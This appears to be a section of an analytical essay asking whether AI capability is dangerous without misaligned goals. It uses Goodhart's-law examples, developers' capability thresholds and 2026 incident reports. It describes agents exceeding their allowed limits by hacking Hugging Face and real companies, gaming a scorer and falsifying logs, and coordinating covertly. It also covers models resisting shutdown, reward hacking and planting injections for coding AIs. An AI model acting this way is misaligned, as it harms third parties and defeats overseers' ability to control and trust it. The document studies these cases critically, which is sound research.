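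A team of experts may not need a general AI. They can interpret the designs, solve the practical problems and adapt when something goes wrong, so people supply the project's general capability. This counts against the idea that AI cannot cause severe harm without being general. Its defenders could still argue that generality is necessary for *widespread* misuse, by people who lack those skills. That is more plausible for biology than for persuasion, where a fast system with a good stock of claims on one subject might be enough. Even for biology, the trial with beginners gives it only weak support so far.

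### Choosing by an imperfect score

An honest user can also cause harm with a goal-free system, because the objective she gives it may not match what she wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A school that wants its pupils to learn may reward teachers for exam results, and some teachers will then drill the pupils in exam technique.

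The same thing happens to any system that searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose the assistant gives every plan for getting the water a score, which is the plan's true value to the organiser plus an error:

$$S = V + E.$$

The plans' true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of plans lie within 10 points of the average. The errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

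If a plan scores 40, the organiser should expect a true value of 20. The value and the error have identical distributions, so on average each accounts for half of the score. More generally, if the standard deviations are $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

which is $s/2$ when they are equal.

A more capable assistant can compare more plans, and the best score rises with the number it compares. With 10 plans, the best score averages about 22 and the true value of that plan averages about 11. With 10,000 plans, the averages are about 54 and 27. The gap between score and value grows from 11 points to 27, so the organiser will be more disappointed if she takes the score literally, but she also gets a much better plan. A growing gap therefore does not prove that more optimisation is doing harm.

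The result changes if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Such errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. As a simplified example, suppose the score is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, but for the remaining one a fault adds between 1,000 and 1,000,000 points, regardless of how good the plan is. The seller's website confirming every order at once might be such a fault.

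| Plans compared | True value of the chosen plan, bell-curve errors | True value of the chosen plan, rare huge errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | 0.0 |

With 10 or 100 plans, the faulty score is the better guide, because the assistant usually encounters no fault and makes no error. With 1,000 plans, it encounters at least one fault 63% of the time, and whenever it does, it picks a faulty plan. With 10,000, it almost always picks a faulty plan, and the organiser does about as well as if they had chosen at random.

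The most likely explanation for a very high score depends on the shape of the tail. Under the bell curve, a score of 60 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a value of 30 and an error of 30 than from a value of 0 and an error of 60, because two fairly unusual numbers are far more likely than one extremely unusual one. If errors are occasionally huge, a high enough score is most likely the result of a single fault, so it provides almost no information about the plan's value.

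Heavy tails cause this problem only if the errors have a heavier tail than the true values. If a few plans are also enormously better than the rest, a high score may mean the assistant has found one of them.

The calculation also assumes that the quality of the score stays the same as the assistant improves. A more capable assistant would optimise a flawed score harder, but it might also understand better what the organiser wants and help to make the score more accurate. If it halved the standard deviation of the bell-curve errors, the true value would account for 80% of the score instead of half.

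### From a bad score to a loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this kind of reasoning to argue that developers who keep optimising general-purpose AI without limit are liable to lose control of it. In their argument, training is the search, and the options are possible trained models instead of plans.

Training may not produce a model that satisfies its objective. A network may be too small to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best weights. One image classifier was trained on so many pictures of insects on leaves that it could fail to recognise an insect against another background.

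Maier and colleagues treat the resulting shortfall as the sum of three errors and say that none can be negative. That isn't quite right, since a network that stops training early can do better on new cases than one that fits its data as closely as possible. This mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that no real model satisfies its objective perfectly, but that conclusion is weak by itself because even a tiny shortfall would make it true.

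Next they argue that developers cannot write down what they want. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and vary between cultures, so any formal objective will leave something out. Maier and colleagues add that even one person rarely has a consistent set of preferences that a single function could represent. This is plausible, but the rest of the paper treats "the true goal" as a function and studies how closely the score follows it. If no such function exists, the score has nothing definite to follow. They could reply that this makes it even harder to maximise the right thing.

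The mathematical part draws on work by El-Mhamdi and others on a "strong" form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation makes the true value fall, possibly without limit. Whether this happens depends mostly on whether the gap between score and value has a heavier tail than the value itself. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and they say that nobody can measure the relevant tail for a real AI because nobody can write down the true goal. Even so, they call the strong form a "plausible default".

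Not knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, so this step needs more support. The argument for a heavy tail is that an objective leaves many things out, and the model can get any of them badly wrong. The assistant's objective, for instance, left out care homes. This argument is stronger than it may look, because capping the score doesn't remove the problem. A plan that gets the maximum score and also does terrible damage has a huge gap between score and value, however low that maximum is.

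But a huge gap leads to disaster only if optimisation tends to select the plans that have it. In the table, the faults were independent of the plans' quality, so the worst outcome was an average plan. The true value can fall below that only if high-scoring plans tend to be harmful. Sometimes they are, as when the quickest way to get the water is to strip every shop. In other cases, many harmless plans get full marks and the assistant has no reason to prefer a harmful one.

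As an example of this problem, Maier and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly to collect points, never finishing the race. They also mention reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess set-up to record a win. Both examples show that a system can meet its stated objective without doing what people intended, though the damage did not grow without limit in either case.

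The paper relies on instrumental convergence to get from a badly optimised model to a loss of control, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on it. They argue that training will favour models that stay switched on, gain resources and resist restrictions, because such models score better. This argument has the same difficulties as the power-seeking theorems. It also changes the danger from a model that is good at satisfying a flawed objective to one that has a misaligned goal and protects it. So the paper is an argument that misspecification leads to misaligned goals, and it gives less support to the claim that capability is dangerous without them.

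They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or using smaller models. They say nobody can locate the point where optimisation turns harmful, so it is hard to know where to set the limit. In the example, a limit of 100 plans works well and a limit of 1,000 doesn't, but someone who did not know how common the faults were could not tell in advance which limit would work. A cautious limit would still reduce the risk, but developers would give up benefits that might have been safe to pursue.

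### Rules that start from capability

Although these arguments are not settled, legislators and companies have already adopted several rules that take effect when a system becomes capable enough, whatever its goals.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems according to their use, but it has a separate category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk, but proving that it has no goals would not be enough, because people could still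 misuse it.

The Act's definition covers the most advanced models in the field rather than those above a fixed level of danger, so some model would qualify even if all of them were harmless. The amount of computation is also only a proxy for capability, and Goodhart's law applies to it too. A developer could stay just below the threshold, or get better results by letting a smaller model reason for longer.

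The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

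Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons. It meets the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as meeting the lower threshold. It judges that the model falls short of the higher one, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

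Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published that judgement. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. The objection has some force, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. A model that made every such expert twice as productive without replacing any of them would be dangerous and could still fall below the threshold.

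Neither these rules nor Google DeepMind's tests imply that capability alone is enough to cause harm. Capability is a convenient trigger partly because testers can measure it, at least roughly, while nobody has a reliable test for an unknown standing goal. A capability trigger also covers misuse, where the model's goals hardly matter.

Anthropic's products show that the harm people can do with a model depends on more than its capability. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. The two models have the same weights, and so the same underlying capability, but Fable 5 has extra filters that pass many requests about biology and computer security to a weaker model. A stranger can therefore do much less harm with Fable 5 unless he gets past the filters. Anthropic admits that a determined and well-resourced state might do so by stealing the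 weights.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for focusing on a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than on its capability. People can control how much power a capable system gets, they say. If the organiser gives her assistant a spending limit of £2,500, the assistant cannot buy up every shop within twenty miles, however capable it is. They recommend familiar precautions such as restricting a system's permissions, monitoring what it does and building in ways to stop it.

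Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Anthropic's difficulty in telling dangerous research from legitimate research supports this doubt. They would therefore put most of the defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and in the security of the systems that criminals attack. Whether those defences can be good enough depends on the threat. Nobody can undo the spread of a disease the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

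"AI as Normal Technology" argues that businesses will notice misspecified objectives early. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Gradual adoption works well for faults that show up often, but less well for the rare, huge errors in the earlier example. A company that ran 20 trials in which the assistant compared ten plans would have only an 18% chance of encountering the fault at all. If it then trusted a stronger version to compare 10,000 plans for a large client, the fault would almost certainly determine which plan the assistant chose. Gradual adoption protects people only if later tasks are similar enough to earlier ones, and a more general system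 is useful because it can take on tasks that are different.

Capability is also harder to separate from power if a capable system can persuade people to give it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's experiments are some evidence against this prediction, since the AI beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give money away. But the participants were donating part of a £1 bonus to a good cause, which is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over a password or a bank account.

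Limiting an AI's power may do little to prevent misuse, because the user can supply his own. The reseller has his own money and van, and could follow the assistant's advice without giving it access to anything. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor propose are better suited to systems that act for themselves, where the rules already partly reflect their view. When the European Commission decides whether to classify a model as a systemic risk, it can consider, among other criteria, the tools the model can use and how many people use it. Anthropic's description of the risk from misaligned AI likewise covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

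## Tests and incidents that separate capability from goals

To find out whether capability is dangerous by itself, researchers would have to vary it while holding a system's goals fixed. They could give a weak assistant and a strong one the same standing goals and the same request for 5,000 bottles of water, and compare the damage. Then they could do the reverse, keeping the assistant's ability the same and changing only what it pursues. Here is one made-up result, showing how often each version causes serious harm:

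| | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misaligned goals | 1% of runs | 1% of runs |
| A misaligned goal | 2% of runs | 40% of runs |

These numbers would support the view that capability multiplies harm from other sources. If capability were dangerous without misaligned goals, the top-right figure would also be higher, say 20%.

Researchers can rarely run this test on the AI systems that companies actually use. Developers usually make a model more capable by training it further, and training changes its habits along with its skills. They often change its instructions, tools and safeguards as well. Standing goals are hard to detect, so it is often unclear which row of the table a system belongs in. A weak model's good record is also ambiguous, because the model may have the same bad habits as a stronger one but fail whenever it acts on them.

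Researchers can still compare runs of one model that differ only in the task, the instructions or the time available. The weights are the same in every run, so whatever habits training produced are the same too. Some of the most useful evidence from the summer of 2026 comes from such comparisons.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves it broke in. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would count as failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

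About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

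Within hours of starting their message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag, or answer, for any task. Even then, they kept going because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would check *how* each agent had got its flag. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. (The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart.)

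The scorer that OpenAI actually used made no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In its technical report, OpenAI gives a simpler motive: the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, the company adds that many carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. The two motives suggest different kinds of cheating. An agent that copies a solution is still trying to submit the right answer, whereas one that tries to fool the scorer could also get a wrong answer accepted.

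### Too much effort or a habit of cheating

The agents may have been trying too hard to achieve the objective OpenAI gave them. Or training may have taught the model to cheat, in which case its agents would have looked for ways around many other tests too.

The tasks provide some evidence of excessive effort. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these 198 are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that a model had solved. The agents seem to have cheated mostly when they couldn't succeed honestly, whereas a model that preferred cheating would presumably have cheated on the easier tasks too.

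OpenAI also gave the agents different reasoning budgets, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. This is the closest the incident comes to varying capability with goals fixed, because a model can achieve more with the same weights when it has longer to work. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the board. If the chance were 2% an hour, 18% of agents would find it within 10 hours and 64% within 50, even if they became no more capable.

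The evidence that the model had learned to cheat comes from its training records, in which OpenAI later found that complicated forms of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI describes another agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that had no way to set the time. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

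An earlier message board began in May, when an agent that was missing a file during training left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began adding their own. The internal model was in training while this board existed. OpenAI wiped it before the July tests, and the agents then built another by a different method. They worked out the new method themselves, but training may already have taught them that such a board was worth building. So the July board is weaker evidence than it first appears that the agents can handle unfamiliar situations.

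The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined, only three to six agents considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, and none did.

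Excessive effort also doesn't easily explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information about the scorer. One agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to waste it, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It wasn't maximising its own score, and helping its peers looks more like a standing goal than excessive effort.

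A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, and the agents treated requests from peers as instructions. In another case, an agent decided it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without permission. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission. The agent had taken that objective from another agent, not from OpenAI's prompt or a malicious user.

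Excessive effort and learned cheating are compatible explanations of the incident. A reward that counts a copied program as a success is a misspecified objective, and a model trained on such rewards may keep cheating where it earns nothing. If the model is then given an impossible task and a large budget, it has a reason to cheat and the time to do it. This seems the most likely account, though OpenAI says only that the rewards for cheating may have contributed. The model presumably also became more capable during training, so the rise in complicated cheating could partly reflect greater skill instead of a stronger inclination to cheat.

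### Agents that refused

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part because it thought another agent's activity was malicious. OpenAI quotes others that walked away, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Some agents already involved in the attack still objected to particular actions. When one of them proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first accepted the veto.

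These refusals show that an agent's capability didn't determine whether it would attack. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, with the same training, so those that refused were probably about as capable as those that joined. If the model had a single fixed goal that required the attack, it is hard to see why some copies would decline. Small differences in what an agent read or happened to think first may have determined whether it joined.

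The refusals made little difference, because the other agents could carry on without the ones that refused. If each of 1,000 agents had a 1% chance of joining a harmful project, about ten would probably still join. Developers who want to prevent such an attack therefore need models that almost always refuse, or some other way to stop the few that don't.

### Same ability, different instructions

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. OpenAI says this setup can reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. Some of the instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

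This is nearly the reverse of the earlier comparison, since the model's underlying ability stays the same while its instructions change. On this test at least, capability wasn't enough to make the behaviour common. But OpenAI changed the software around the model along with the instructions, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that this software also affects what a model can do. The result is preliminary and comes from a company with an interest in showing that its public products are safe.

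Even a hundredfold drop in the share of agents that would attack infrastructure may not be enough. If that share would otherwise be 5% of 20,000 agents, the drop would still leave ten attackers, and in July it took only one agent to start the main message board.

OpenAI also concluded that it should have watched the agents more closely, and says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, from the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, summed up the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages from other agents. Developers can't count on that combination staying rare, because they want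 models to persist at hard problems and work in teams.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and his co-authors had six days at OpenAI's offices. They believe their records cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board, but the records contain far more text than three people could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

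Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to spot. The agents seemed to talk mostly about fooling the automatic scorer and rarely about hiding from people. If so, that counts against the idea that they were trying to escape human control.

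The investigators couldn't run the internal model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So their report is good evidence of what the agents were after. The evidence that they had learned to cheat in training comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. (They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their noting it.)

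A later event suggests that the problem wasn't confined to one version of a model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same OpenAI service. This second model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the second model differed from the first in its final stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. But the two may have shared much of their earlier training, and the material left behind gave the later agents a head start.

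### What the models thought they were allowed to do

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were looking for flags in fictional companies. The prompt told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests with it.

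Suppose someone tells the charity organiser's assistant that it is in a rehearsal with imaginary shops, and it then empties every real shop in town. Its goals may be fine, and its objective may be what the organiser intended. The harm comes from its false belief that the shops are imaginary. Whether the assistant is also misaligned depends on what it does once it has evidence that the shops are real. Anthropic's three models responded differently to such evidence.

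Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, couldn't reach its fictional target in four of the runs and found a real company with the same name. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two of these runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It copied passwords and other credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

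Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public website, expecting only the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It needed an email address to sign up for the account it used to publish the package, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could get an email address. Anthropic thinks the lengths the model went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

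The newest model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and it considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the internal model, which stopped when it discovered its mistake, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had worked out that its target was real, which would make this a case of misalignment even on Shah and colleagues' narrow definition. Anthropic answers that the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise.

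Mythos 5 is an awkward case because its own reasoning produced the false belief. It considered the correct answer, then found arguments for one that let it continue. A less capable model might never have questioned whether the internet was real, but it might also have been worse at dismissing the evidence. Better reasoning reduces honest mistakes only if the model doesn't use it to justify what it was already going to do.

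The newest model behaved best, which counts against a simple rule that more capable models are more dangerous. But the comparison covers only three models, which faced different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. A better test would give one model the same target under two prompts, one saying truthfully that it can reach the internet and the other saying falsely that it can't. If the model attacked only under the false prompt, its belief that it was offline would be the likely cause. If it attacked under both, the problem would more likely be a habit of putting the task before everything else.

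### The UK institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in late July while testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute tested seven models, and both of Sol's actions came from a single run.

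The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents hadn't broken out of anything. Some contacted real people with harmful files, and others planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. Scientific American reports that the institute called one sequence by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. According to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

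The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the conduct in this incident "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term suggests a genie that grants a wish to the letter, which would make misspecified instructions the main problem. But if all seven models faced the same challenge, the instructions can't fully explain why nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one of them.

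Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action more often than the other models, but this doesn't establish that it has worse goals. It did so in nine of its runs, Sol did so in one, and the other five models never did. If the 122 runs were divided evenly, each model had about 17, and the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol would be large. But Mythos 5 may also have been better at thinking of such actions, and the five models that took none may have lacked the skill. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute itself said people should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

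In September, the institute published a comparison that looks closer to a test of capability. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Everything in these tests was simulated.

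Astra is the more capable model and completed the attack more than four times as often, as one would expect if capability alone made AI dangerous. But a model has to try an attack *and* succeed to complete it, so the same two percentages could result from quite different causes. Both explanations in this table use invented attempt and success rates:

| Explanation | Model | Runs in which it tries | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
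| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra is only more skilful | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 19.4% | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32.4% | 90% | 29.2% |
| Astra is only more inclined to attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 90% | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32.4% | 90% | 29.2% |

Astra may have the same bad habit as the other model and be more dangerous only because it is more skilful. Alternatively, it may be no more skilful, but its training may have made it more inclined to attack. Counting failed attempts as well as completed ones would help distinguish these explanations, but an attempt rate can also depend on skill, since a model won't try an attack it can't come up with.

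A model may also treat an attack as harmless if it recognises that the target is simulated. If Astra was better than Sol at recognising the simulation, some of the difference between them might not carry over to real systems. The comparison is a good reason to be more careful with Astra, but it can't show whether the extra danger comes from ability or inclination.

### Whether more capable models fail more consistently

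Controlled experiments give up some realism so that researchers can change one thing at a time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, which is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

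$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose three assistants each have to order 5,000 bottles of water, and each makes the same average squared error:

| Bottles ordered in repeated runs | Bias | Standard deviation | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 4,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 3,600 half the time, 4,800 the other half | −800 | 600 | 36% |
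| 4,000 half the time, 6,000 the other half | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

The assistant that always orders 4,000 bottles behaves like one with a slightly different target, while the one that alternates between 4,000 and 6,000 averages the correct 5,000 but is unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the openly available Qwen3 models, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to fail more consistently on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned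 what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably.

These results weaken the idea that a model will automatically come to pursue an unwanted goal steadily as it becomes more capable. They are less reassuring about accidents. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause failures more like industrial accidents, which don't require a misaligned goal. For example, an assistant that usually orders the right amount of water but occasionally buys every shop's entire stock would be dangerous.

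Their measure doesn't identify goals directly, though. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge will make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias even though the model isn't pursuing an unusual goal. And a model with a misaligned goal might look erratic if it pursued that goal only when it detected a good opportunity.

The attack on Hugging Face may not contradict their prediction, even though hundreds of agents worked for days and nearly all of them converged on the same project. Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs of a model, whereas OpenAI's agents read one another's messages. A message board can make agents act consistently even if each would have acted differently alone. Teams of agents may therefore fail more consistently than tests of single agents would suggest.

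### Instrumental goals and unclear instructions

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals, which a system adopts as a means to some other objective. It compared models trained by directly rewarding success at tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected more instrumental goals in the first group. In one case, a model with the objective of making money tried to copy itself, although nobody had mentioned copying.

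This is an example of a person's objective leading to behaviour the person didn't ask for, without the model needing a goal beforehand. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the two groups of models differ in ability as well as training. A stronger model may think of copying itself because it can think of more plans. To separate the effects of ability and training, researchers would need equally capable models that had received different rewards.

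Shutdown tests come closer to a fair comparison. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for another problem would cause the computer to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown and finished the problems. This looks like the self-preservation that the power-seeking theorems lead people to expect, but the models also had an unfinished task and may not have known which instruction took priority.

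Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, tested that possibility in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main objective. When they stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared, both in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The weights stayed the same, so the models' abilities and any standing goals from training did too. The ambiguous instructions were probably the main cause of the resistance in these three models.

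*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes interfered with being shut down even when explicitly told not to, in some set-ups up to 97% of the time. The rate depended considerably on the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt. These models may have valued staying switched on, or training may have pushed them so hard to finish tasks that they ignored anything in the way. Shutting a model down when it has nothing left to finish would help to distinguish these explanations, because only a model that valued staying on would have a reason to resist.

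| Case | Objective given | What the system did | Explanation it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Retrieve a flag by using one specified weakness | Communicated without permission and attacked a real company, mainly to learn how to fool the scorer | A habit of cheating that training rewarded, together with impossible tasks and large budgets |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a flag in a supposed simulation | Recognised that its target was real and continued | A false belief at first, then putting the task before the evidence |
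| Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Find a flag in a supposed simulation | Published harmful software after persuading itself that nothing was real | A false belief that its own reasoning protected |
| Anthropic's internal model | Find a flag in a supposed simulation | Broke into a real system and stopped on realising this | A false belief |
| UK institute, July | Solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | Unclear, because the models differ in both ability and training |
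| UK institute, September | Complete a simulated cybersecurity task | Completed attacks outside the task in 29.2% of runs (Astra) and 6.3% (Sol) | Greater skill, greater inclination or both |
| *The Hot Mess of AI* | Answer questions and complete programming tasks | Failed less consistently after longer reasoning | Accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal |
| He and colleagues' test | Make money | Tried to copy itself | An instrumental goal that came from the assigned objective |
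| Shutdown tests | Solve maths problems and allow a shutdown | Sometimes disabled the shutdown, but three models stopped doing so after clearer instructions | Ambiguous instructions in those three models, and an unknown cause in others |
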